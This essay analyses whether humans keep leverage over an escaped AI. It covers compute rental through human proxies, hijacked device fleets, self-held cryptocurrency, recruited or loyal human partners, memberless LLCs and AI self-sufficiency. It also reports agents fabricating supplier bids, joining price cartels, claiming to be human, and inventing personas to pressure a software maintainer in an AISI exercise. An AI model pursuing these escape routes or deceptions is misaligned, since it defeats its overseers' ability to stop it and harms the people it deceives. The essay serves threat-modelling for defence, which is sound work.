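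Even a perfect identity check would not show a provider that a customer is renting a server for somebody else. An AI that could not pass the check itself could therefore still get a server through a person willing to lend their name.

### Could the rental market be closed?

Participants in the online debate disagreed about whether governments and providers could deny compute to an AI that had money and someone to sign contracts for it. One thought it would be hard to stop an AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from spending the money on compute, and that the more copies an AI runs, the easier they are to detect. This position is strong if defenders can watch a few large providers, because the providers want to keep their reputations and already know how to refuse customers.

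The people on the other side pointed out that there are many sellers, that nobody keeps track of GPUs around the world, and that some sellers ask for hardly any identification. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without an identity check. Even if the United States and its allies adopted strict rules, other countries might keep lax ones to attract AI business. Some newer sellers never planned to be cloud companies. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes AI firms with spare servers and the brokers who arrange the deals. A rule written for the large cloud companies could easily miss a startup that sublets its machines for a few months.

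The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and both can be right. The participant who argued most fully that the market could not be closed claimed only that it might be difficult to shut rogue AIs down completely. He also thought that the world could keep them away from most of the GPU supply, and that their position would get worse as sellers handled newer and better chips more carefully. His opponents mostly argued that escaped AIs could not compete with the leading companies.

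How much compute an AI needs before it is dangerous is still in dispute, and the memory calculation is useful here. Someone who wants sixteen linked servers has few sellers to choose from and will stand out among their customers, so checks on large rentals could plausibly keep a frontier-sized model from finding hardware to run on. A model that fits on one GPU can go to almost any seller, including a shop that sells gaming computers, and no identity rule that governments are likely to adopt would cover them all. Strict checks would still help defenders by raising the small model's costs and making $t_{rep}$ longer, even if they never cut off its access to hardware.

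### Whether hardware alone would end the leverage

An AI that owned its server would no longer depend on a hosting provider, the only supplier that can shut it down within moments and without anyone's permission. Others could still stop it, but they would be slower and would need to know more. The police need an address and a legal ground, and they would not act at all in a country whose government wanted to protect the AI. The AI would then depend on that government, which could shut it down whenever their interests diverged. Owning the server increases the time defenders need to stop the AI, but does not by itself put the machine beyond their reach.

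The hijacked fleet comes closer to doing so. It has no seller and no single address, and an AI could build it without money or allies. Defenders would have to clear it device by device, though some owners would throw their boxes away. For now, the fleet's weak hardware offsets much of this advantage, since even a fleet of Kimwolf's size would have no more computing power than about five servers with eight H100s each. This limit will offer less protection if small models keep improving as quickly as they did between the two generations of Qwen.

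Suppose the invented model somehow bought its server and had Tomas put it in his garage. The model would no longer depend on the cloud company, but it would still have to pay for electricity, and Tomas could unplug the server.

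## Funds: how long money lasts and who can freeze it

Money can buy a replacement for any service that some seller still offers, though it can't itself run a model or restart one that the cloud company has switched off. With enough money, the model could have rented a second server before the shutdown, or moved to a more expensive provider when the first became suspicious. Money shortens $t_{rep}$ for nearly all of an AI's suppliers, whereas owning a server frees it from only one.

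### Who holds the money

The 4,800 dollars in Tomas's account are a debt that the payment company owes him. The company can withhold payment while it questions him, and a court can order it not to pay. A customer who leaves coins with a cryptocurrency exchange (a firm that trades them for other coins and for ordinary money) is in the same position, because the exchange holds the keys and the customer has only a claim against it.

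When someone holds the private key to their bitcoin, there is no middleman who could freeze it, because the network processes any transfer with a valid signature. The holder deals with an institution only when exchanging the coins, and the exchange can then ask who is selling and freeze the proceeds.

Stablecoins fall in between. A company issues these tokens and promises to redeem them, usually for a dollar each. Users control them with a private key, but the issuer may be able to block an address. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, does this often. In April 2026 it froze 344 million dollars at two addresses on information from US authorities, as yyctrader reports in *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*. That brought the total it had frozen worldwide to more than 4.4 billion dollars, including 2.1 billion in cooperation with the United States.

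EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide, reports 4,858 blocked addresses and over $2.24 billion frozen in twelve months. Only 3.6 percent of blocked addresses have ever been unblocked. An AI would find it especially hard to recover its money because it cannot go to court, and anyone who went on its behalf would have to explain where the money came from.

Over those twelve months, Tether froze an average of about 461,000 dollars per address, nearly a hundred times what the hypothetical model has saved. Many of the freezes may have been small, but Tether presumably gives low priority to a modest balance that nobody has complained about. It also has to know which address to block. Its power to freeze funds therefore supports premise 2, that suppliers can refuse, but does little to support premise 4, that defenders find out in time.

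Holding a key on a rented machine has a weakness of its own. Whoever controls the machine can usually read its disks and memory, and anyone with the key can move the coins. A cloud company that knew what it was hosting might therefore be able to take funds that no bank could freeze. (Some processors encrypt their memory against the host, which makes this harder.)

### How long a balance lasts

Startups use the word runway for the time until their money runs out. For an AI with funds $F$, daily cost $C$ and daily income $I$, the runway in days is

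$$R = \frac{F}{C - I}$$

and it has no end once income covers cost. At 480 dollars a day, 50,000 dollars last 104 days. If the AI also earns 300 dollars a day, its balance falls by only 180 a day and lasts 278 days.

The figure of 480 dollars a day comes from the invented case, but it matches the low end of real prices. At the prices Palisade's researchers give for H100s, eight would cost 20 to 32 dollars an hour, or 480 to 768 a day. At the high end, the hypothetical model would lose 248 dollars a day instead of gaining 40, and its 4,800 dollars would run out in 19 days.

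| What the AI rents | Cost per day | Runway of 50,000 dollars, no income | The same with 300 dollars a day of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU at 2 dollars an hour | 48 dollars | 2.9 years | No end |
| Eight H100s, lower price | 480 dollars | 104 days | 278 days |
| Eight H100s, higher price | 768 dollars | 65 days | 107 days |
| Sixteen such servers, lower price | 7,680 dollars | 6.5 days | 6.8 days |

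The size of the model affects how long money lasts far more than a few months' savings do. A sum that would run a frontier-sized model for less than a week could run an AI that fits on one GPU for years.

*AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) points out that an agent, unlike a person, would always know exactly when its resources would run out. It could also delay this by using less computing power and accepting worse results. If the hypothetical model cut back to four GPUs, its rent would fall to $240 a day, which an income of $300 a day would cover if customers accepted the lower-quality work.

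The formula can't give a precise runway because it assumes that income is steady and funds stay available. A marketplace can reduce $I$ to zero overnight by closing the model's profile, and a payment company can do the same to $F$ by freezing the account. The hypothetical model could run indefinitely on its current income, but if the marketplace closed its profile, its funds would last ten days.

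### Ways of earning

Rohlf does not believe in AI takeover but thinks ordinary online work could pay for an agent's upkeep, since a machine can work around the clock and may need only pennies per transaction. But at five cents a job, the hypothetical model would have to finish 9,600 jobs a day, or one every nine seconds, to pay its rent. Rewards for reporting security flaws would help more, because a single reward can reach tens of thousands of dollars.

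Honest work may also earn the AI little, a problem Rohlf does not discuss. The model's customers could rent a commercial model themselves, so they have little reason to pay a freelancer much more than that would cost. As agents get better at a kind of work, its price should fall towards the cost of running them. That leaves a thin margin for an escaped AI that rents a whole server and pays for its idle hours.

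An AI could earn more through crime. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about 5 million dollars, which would cover costs of 480 dollars a day for 28 years. But Rohlf notes that an attack would draw in the police and security researchers. It would also give an exchange or a stablecoin issuer a reason to freeze the money. Another way for an AI to earn is to mine cryptocurrency on processors it doesn't pay for, as the agent linked to Alibaba did.

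### Simulated and real shops

Most of the evidence on whether an agent can keep a business going comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents by letting them run shops. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a year. The agent starts with 500 dollars, owes 2 dollars a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices. Some suppliers cheat, some deliveries never arrive, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

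Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over 8,000 dollars and Google's Gemini 3 Pro just under 5,500. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record 11,182 dollars in a later version with competing agents, which is not directly comparable. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about 63,000 dollars, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites this estimate to show how much the models could still improve.

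All of these sums are small compared with the rent. Opus 5's whole balance would pay for the hypothetical server for 23 days, and the human's would pay for about four months. The sums are small partly because a vending machine is a tiny business, so the benchmark is better evidence of whether an agent can stay on task for a year than of how much it could earn.

To make its money, Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, an earlier model, still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and earned less than they did. Cheating probably earns more in the simulation than it would outside, because real customers who don't get their refund can ask their bank to take the money back. A payment company that sees enough of these claims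 will close the seller's account.

Real shops have been harder. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money, claimed to be human, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

In the second phase, newer models took over. Anthropic gave them software for tracking customers and stock, and required them to check prices and delivery times before quoting. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. A second agent acted as chief executive, and in one message it reported revenue so far of 2,649 dollars against a quarterly target of 15,000. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them, so Anthropic doubts that it helped. Claudius nearly signed an onion contract that a 1958 law forbids,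 and offered someone a security job at 10 dollars an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a physical shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at 7,500 dollars a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, 100,000 dollars and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna hired painters, interviewed staff and ordered far too many candles. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that the shop, by its own estimate, had to take in about 500 dollars a day to break even. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) says the shop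 had no signs or price tags.

Accounts of the shop's losses differ. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down 62,000 dollars after four months. A month later, SFGate's reporter, whom Slashdot quotes, found 60,000 dollars left, which means a loss of only 40,000. One figure may count losses and the other cash in hand. At the first rate the money would last another two and a half months, and at the second about seven and a half. Either way, a company that started with 100,000 dollars and a good location was running out of money. SFGate's reporter added that revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

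Andon's café in Stockholm is doing no better under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. It opened in mid-April 2026 with a little over 21,000 dollars. Within weeks it had made 5,700 dollars in sales and had less than 5,000 dollars left, though Daily Sabah notes that much of the money went on one-time costs. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days Mona's tokens alone cost as much as the café took in, or more, leaving nothing from sales for coffee, rent or wages.

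However, the shops' results may understate what an agent could earn online. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, says the office vending business now does about as well as people could do it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon is also more interested in where agents fail than in profit. An escaped AI would be unlikely to open a gift shop when it could do work such as programming, which requires no lease or stock.

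But the shop agents had help that an escaped AI would lack. Andon signed the leases, legally employed Luna's staff and stepped in when things went wrong. Andon's people would also restock the office machines for a fee, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A shop assistant told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could open a business account, keep it open and earn enough to cover its costs without a company behind it.

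### Payment systems for agents

Claudius could create payment links for customers, but Anthropic gave it no way to pay for anything itself, so a human checked every purchase. Luna has a debit card on an account that the founders funded. They can take the card away, and the bank can block it.

Large companies are building similar arrangements for the public. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google added shopping features to ChatGPT and Gemini throughout 2025 and early 2026, and that in April Anthropic published the results of Project Deal, a commerce pilot among its own staff. An agent that shops for a user spends the user's money. The user can withdraw permission, the bank can refuse the payment, and the AI company can switch the feature off.

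In September 2026 Andon began offering its platform, Pion, to outsiders through a waiting list. Pion gives an agent email, a phone, a browser and access to banking so that it can run a company someone has handed it. This is closer to what an escaped AI would want, because the agent works continuously and nobody has to approve each step. But the owner, the bank and Andon could each still cut it off. An agent that paid from a cryptocurrency wallet would need none of the three, and only the seller could stop the payment, or the issuer if the coins were stablecoins.

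These systems could weaken defenders even if no agent gets its own account. Once thousands of companies let agents pay their bills, a cloud provider can no longer treat machine-like customer behavior as a warning sign.

### Whether money alone would end the leverage

Suppose the invented model got 5 million dollars in Bitcoin and held the key itself. Anthony Aguirre expects an escaped AI to look for funds of this kind, according to Gulf News. The model could pay its server rent for 28 years. But the cloud company could still switch the server off at any time, even if the model had paid a year in advance.

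The money would make the model safer only if the model spent it before anyone acted, for instance by running copies on ten servers from ten companies. That would cost 4,800 dollars a day, and the money would last just under three years instead of 28. Defenders would then need ten companies to refuse service instead of one. A large fortune can therefore make it much harder for defenders to use the window, although the companies could still revoke access to all ten servers.

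Money is also useful to an AI only if sellers will accept it. A government can forbid companies to deal with an AI it has identified, and most large providers would obey. Some small ones might not, particularly if the AI offered several times the market price, and a rich AI would need only a few such sellers. A small model could find them more easily than a frontier-sized one, which has few sellers to choose from however much it can pay.

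Five million dollars would also buy a server, but somebody would still have to sign for it, find a room for it and plug it in. The model could pay that person well, and they might go to the police anyway after finding out that an AI was paying them.

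## Human partners: hired, deceived, coerced or loyal

If Tomas found out that an AI was paying him, his response would depend on why he had been helping. In the invented case, he has been deceived into thinking he does paperwork for a software firm, and he would probably stop if he learned the truth.

Tomas could do the same paperwork for other reasons. A hired Tomas knows his employer is an AI, or suspects it and prefers not to ask. He works for the fee, so he stops when the money runs out or when he realises he could go to prison. A coerced Tomas also knows, but he works because the AI is threatening to publish something about him, and he stops once somebody can protect him. A loyal Tomas knows what he is helping and carries on after hearing the order to stop. Perhaps nothing anyone could tell or offer him would change his mind.

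Only the loyal Tomas fits premise 5, because the other three provide help that they could withdraw. A police officer could have given each of those three a reason to do so by explaining what the software firm really was, offering protection and describing the penalty. Freezing the AI's funds would also make the hired helper leave. To stop the loyal one, the police would have to arrest him or take away his equipment.

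A helper's motives can change. Tomas has unknowingly signed false statements for six months, and when he learns the truth he may keep quiet for fear of being punished for them. He is then close to being coerced, although the AI has not threatened him. Defenders could make it easier for him to leave by promising leniency to people who report themselves. Someone who helps because the AI has promised him a good position after it takes over is best seen as a hired helper who will be paid later. Freezing the AI's accounts would not deter him, but signs that the AI was losing might.

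### An employee who believes the AI is being wronged

Suppose an engineer at the company that built the model becomes convinced that it is conscious and that retraining it would amount to destroying someone. When her employer orders her to delete a copy, she takes it home and runs it instead.

She fits the definition of "loyal" because it concerns what she does, and she keeps helping the AI after an order to stop. The word is a little odd for her, since she may not share any of the AI's aims or want it to have power over anyone.

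It is harder to say whether she is deceived. If the AI exaggerated its distress to win her over, she might stop helping if she found out, just as Tomas would. On a strict reading, knowing what the AI is includes knowing its aims, and by that standard she is deceived. But nobody can yet prove what a model's aims are, and the evidence would come from the company she thinks is committing the wrong. The truth could stop her only if she believed it, so defenders would have to treat her as a loyal partner until someone she trusted could convince her.

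She might also be right about the model. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) names Jeff Sebo and Robert Long among the experts who think AI might be conscious now or become so. The definition can leave this open, because a person with good moral reasons can keep a misaligned AI running as effectively as a fanatic can. It should not cover people who only protest, since protest alone doesn't keep the AI running.

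The best-known real case of a person siding with an AI went no further than protest. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He looked for a lawyer to represent it and took his case to the press. Google suspended him and then fired him. His campaign was public and did not put a copy of LaMDA out of Google's reach. His conduct is little evidence of what another engineer would do, especially if a model asked that engineer for more than a lawyer.

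### What a person can do that software cannot

A human partner can sign a lease for an AI, which can't be a tenant itself, and can also pass the identity check, carry in the server and keep other people out of the room.

A person can also act while the AI is switched off, which matters more for the argument. A stopped model cannot look for a new server, but a partner with a copy of the weights on a disk can do the looking. The AI is then off only for as long as the search ($t_{rep}$) outlasts the time it could keep running ($t_{run}$):

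$$t_{off} = \max(0,\; t_{rep} - t_{run})$$

If the cloud company ends the rental and a loyal Tomas needs two days to rent another server and load the weights, the AI stops running for two days and then resumes. Without him, the cutoff would have been permanent. To stop the AI for good, defenders would have to keep Tomas from ever getting a suitable machine, and he can buy one in a shop if the model is small.

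One loyal partner is enough to replace a server or money that defenders have taken from a misaligned AI, though sustaining a whole population of AIs may take more people. This makes the partner more useful to the AI than a server or a sum of money.

### A company without human members

Some legal scholars think an AI could get a legal identity without anyone like Tomas, by using a limited liability company (LLC). This is an American form of business whose owners, called members, do not have to pay its debts. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how the company is run. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that an LLC could have no members. A founder would set up the company, adopt an agreement under which it does whatever a certain program decides, transfer the program's equipment to the company, and resign. The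 program could then sign contracts and own property through the company, although the law still would not recognise the program itself as a person.

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, answered that courts would not tolerate this. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and Scherer concluded that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that a definition cannot override a statute's working rules, and that New York's own rules allow an LLC to go without members for a time. Under a model act that many states have copied, a company is dissolved after 90 days without a member, while New York allows 180. Bayern regards these limits as defaults that an operating agreement can change.

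He also describes ways around the objection. Two companies could own each other, so that each company's only member was the other company. Or a company could have a thousand scattered members who had to agree almost unanimously before they could interfere with the program. Only one state's courts would have to accept such an arrangement, because the other states leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it was founded. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) concluded that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such companies.

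LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepted the legal claim but was alarmed by it, arguing that governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register. An algorithm could therefore trade and accumulate wealth through a company without anyone noticing. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, because they would be hard to catch and impossible to punish. One company would be enough to start with, since it could found others.

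Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, but AI Frontiers points out that these laws do not settle whether a non-person can run a corporation. According to *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* (2025), two of those states, Utah and Tennessee, along with Wyoming, let companies organise themselves around smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed rules automatically. Software can therefore play a large part in managing such a company, though people may still hold votes in it.

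Delaware, where many American companies are registered, may go further. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe an "artificial intelligence company" run day to day by an AI agent. Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the project. The company would still have one member, a person or another entity, who must supply it with enough capital. It would have to log its activities and tell its business partners that it is an authorised test. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it, and the whole programme would end after 30 months. They argue that without a legal structure for such companies, this activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

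Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, expected a bill next year and asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, from liability. During the dependence window, though, Delaware's version looks safer than Bayern's. It has a named member, a log and an official who can shut it down, so an AI that wanted to hide would have little use for it.

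Bayern's company would replace Tomas's signature, and one participant in the online debate about escaped AIs thought that an AI could legally rent its servers through such a company. But the hypothetical model could still lose this arrangement, because a cloud provider could refuse the company as a customer and, as Bayern himself accepts, a state might bring an action to dissolve it. A company with no people in it also cannot plug in a server or restart the model after a shutdown.

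### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally found evidence of how an AI treats possible helpers. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

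Scientific American reports that AISI said it had seen no clearer example of sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour towards a real person without a specific instruction. AISI found no evidence of real harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and an error in some of the instructions led agents to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI cannot be sure when the agents understood that the people were real. The agents were trying to solve the exercise, so this is not evidence that they would recruit people to survive.

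The maintainer's job was to inspect code, so the maintainer could refuse bad code without finding out who was asking. Tomas has much less to inspect, because the invoices he handles are for work that somebody really did. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The actions had also begun three days before an alarm about unusual network traffic led staff to them.

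### How persuasive models are

A loyal partner has to be persuaded, and in text conversations models are now more persuasive than professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first published in June) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were writing to a person or an AI. In three experiments, the persuader argued for a British policy position. The researchers measured how far participants' agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with participants who chatted about a neutral topic.

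| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

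The last gap uses the AI's score in the coached debaters' own experiment, which was slightly higher. The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An AI that had to persuade someone by telephone might therefore lose much of its advantage.

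For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. In September, about four and a half months after the conversation, the researchers gave the same people another pound and could no longer detect any effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but was still larger than the human persuaders' remaining effect.

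### Devoted users

People who have talked to the same model for months may be loyal to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some described the old model as a friend they had lost. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Such relationships are common enough that lawmakers have noticed them. AI Frontiers reports that a Wisconsin bill would have barred AI systems from marrying.

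The GPT-4o campaign is good evidence that users can become attached to a model and that their attachment can change a supplier's decision. It is weak evidence of loyalty in the sense of premise 5, because the users were asking a company to keep selling them a product. This carried no legal risk and did not require them to hide anything or give up more than a subscription fee.

But an AI doesn't need to win over the average user. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If the number were 500 million, and one in ten million were willing to go to prison for a model (an invented rate), there would be 50 such people. Experiments that measure average effects would miss them. An escaped AI would have to search for them, while a model that its developer still runs may already be talking to them. Some people might not need persuading. One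 participant in the online debate expected someone to eventually release a self-supporting AI on purpose, and whoever did so would be a partner from the first day.

### Loyalty under threat of prosecution

An AI can persuade someone to give away a pound in a ten-minute conversation where nobody argues the other side. A partner who faces charges hears from a lawyer, a frightened family and a prosecutor who may offer leniency for cooperation. If the police keep him in custody, the AI can no longer talk to him, and the follow-up results suggest that the effect of a conversation shrinks after it ends. Daily contact over a year might have a more durable effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues say they have not tested repeated conversations, higher stakes, or spoken or face-to-face persuasion.

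Their participants also did not know that they might be talking to an AI, whereas a loyal partner knows it by definition. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. This suggests that an AI might still persuade people who know what it is, but seeing such a label on a political message is very different from learning that one's employer is an AI that has escaped from its developer.

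Prosecution also requires an offence. If the engineer took home her employer's secret weights, she almost certainly committed one. Someone who runs a published model on his own computer and lets it pursue its own aims may be breaking no law until the model harms somebody. The police would then have nothing to threaten him with, so his loyalty would never be tested. Making it an offence to keep running an AI after an official order to stop would give them a penalty to threaten him with. It would also deter hired helpers, who care about the penalty.

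### What partners cost the AI

People talk, quarrel, change their minds and get arrested. Suppose each partner has a chance $p$ per month of giving the AI away, on purpose or not, and that the partners act independently. The chance that $n$ partners keep the secret for $m$ months is

$$(1 - p)^{nm}$$

If each human partner has a 1 percent chance per month of exposing the AI, one partner has a 79 percent chance of keeping the secret for two years, and ten partners have a 9 percent chance of all keeping it. An AI that recruits more helpers so that it can survive the loss of any one of them therefore also raises its risk of exposure. If the monthly risk per partner were a tenth as high, ten partners would keep the secret about as well as one partner at the original risk. So loyalty matters even more for a group than for a single helper, and an AI that relied on ten people who were in it for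 the money would probably not stay hidden for long.

The arrangement can survive exposure if the partners live in a country that protects them. But a partner is a risk to the AI even when no one else knows about the arrangement. Whoever holds the disk with the weights can make demands, sell the AI back to its developer or lose interest. Tomas, hosting the model in his garage, would have more power over it than the cloud company had, because he knows what he is hosting.

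The reply is therefore strong against large networks of helpers but weaker against a single devoted person, who has nobody to quarrel with except the AI. But an AI with only one helper has nobody to take over if it loses that person. If the police arrested Tomas, the server in his garage would keep running, but nobody would be there to pay the electricity bill or replace a failed drive.

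## What the AI would still need from people after it owned its hardware

Suppose Tomas and a friend are now loyal to the model in the garage, and they put up a field of solar panels with batteries and fill a cupboard with spare parts. The model would keep running even if the cloud company, the bank and the power company all refused to deal with them. But the panels and drives came from factories, and when the last spare GPU wears out, neither Tomas nor the model can make another.

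No supplier can now stop this model by withdrawing a service. But AIs and their machines are self-sufficient only if they could survive and multiply with every human gone, and this model is nowhere near that. If the human economy around it stopped, it would stop too, after some months or years. The claim that defenders' leverage lasts only until the AI owns its infrastructure overlooks this remaining dependence.

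### If every human were gone

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone in January 2026 because she found "artificial general intelligence" too vague to forecast. Her milestone applies to a set of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. The set is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every person suddenly died.

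Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair power lines, buildings and chips, and eventually replace them. To multiply, they could at first make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same machines. Once they could gain no more that way, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Later they would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short.

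An AI population does not count as self-sufficient just because it is able to do the work people do. If people still ran the power stations and then died, the AIs might be unable to build robots fast enough to replace them, even if they were capable of running the stations. Cotra accepts this requirement because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of AIs becoming able to do the work. She thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

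She adds that AIs might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical jobs for them, so she warns against waiting until AIs are self-sufficient before putting safeguards in place. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining people are.

### Fifty years instead of ten

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the forecast with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* His median estimate is 50 years. He sees less than a 10 percent chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never will.

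Lee's first reason is durability. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would cost too much in repairs to be useful. Six years earlier, Lee had visited a maker of sidewalk delivery robots and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough as far as he can tell. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot that matches a person, he expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

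He also doubts that AIs would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. The physical work is also spread across many places. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors, and if a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

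Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI would make the thousands of humanoid robots already coming out of factories much more useful. She expects companies to train AIs on the unwritten knowledge, since automating a chip factory would be profitable, and she expects later AIs to work out unfamiliar jobs by reading the manual and trying. She also takes seriously the possibility that very capable AIs could do without humanoid robots by designing small self-replicating machines inspired by biology. Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

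Lee's argument about a vanished workforce is good against a sudden handover but weaker against the gradual one Cotra has in mind, where AIs learn each job while the people who do it are still there to copy. His point about scattered work is stronger, because many of those jobs are too small and odd for anyone to make much money automating them. Lee and Cotra would watch the same evidence over the next few years, mainly how many humanoid robots companies build, how well the robots' hands work and how often the robots break.

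### How many people would be enough

An AI may not need full self-sufficiency. Cotra asked about a weaker milestone, a population of AIs sustained by a thousand unskilled people who wear head cameras and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. He also hoped people would not put up with it.

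Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Cotra meant that a thousand or a few thousand people would work alongside millions of robots, filling the gaps that automation leaves. Lee still disagreed, because those gaps are spread around the world and one person cannot work in Chile and Taiwan at the same time. He would say only that the number was "more than thousands". Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI population running. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number shrinks.

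The number of people an AI needs affects how much leverage they have over it. An AI that needs tens of millions of people cannot recruit them all as loyal partners or keep them all under threat, so it needs an ordinary economy full of people who have never heard of it. These people could stop the AI by stopping work, but they would stop everything else as well, because a miner in Chile digs the same copper for hospitals and for the AI. If the AI needed only a few hundred people, a strike could target it alone, but by then it might have found a few hundred people who would never strike. Cotra makes this last point herself, arguing that once thousands or hundreds of people are enough, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern.

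### Why an AI might keep people alive

AI Impacts, a research group, finds the same dependence reassuring. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running, because nobody would be left to run the grid or make chips. Chip-making has one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few firms at each step and much of the skill in engineers' heads. An AI with long-term goals should not risk them on untested skills. It could test those skills first, but people would notice an AI practising chip-making much more easily than one lying about its aims.

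One reader replied that the argument overstates the obstacles because it doesn't consider how an AI that wanted to solve them would go about it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page that accompanies their book. In their account, the AI doesn't need to build a supply chain from scratch because it can use people's computers, factories and laboratories to build something better, with existing robots making new robot factories, until it no longer needs people.

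This reply is consistent with the facts about chips. On this view, the AI would depend on people for some time, but that dependence would protect them only while it lasted. AI Impacts gives people a reason to expect to survive that period, which is much weaker than a reason to expect to be in charge during it.

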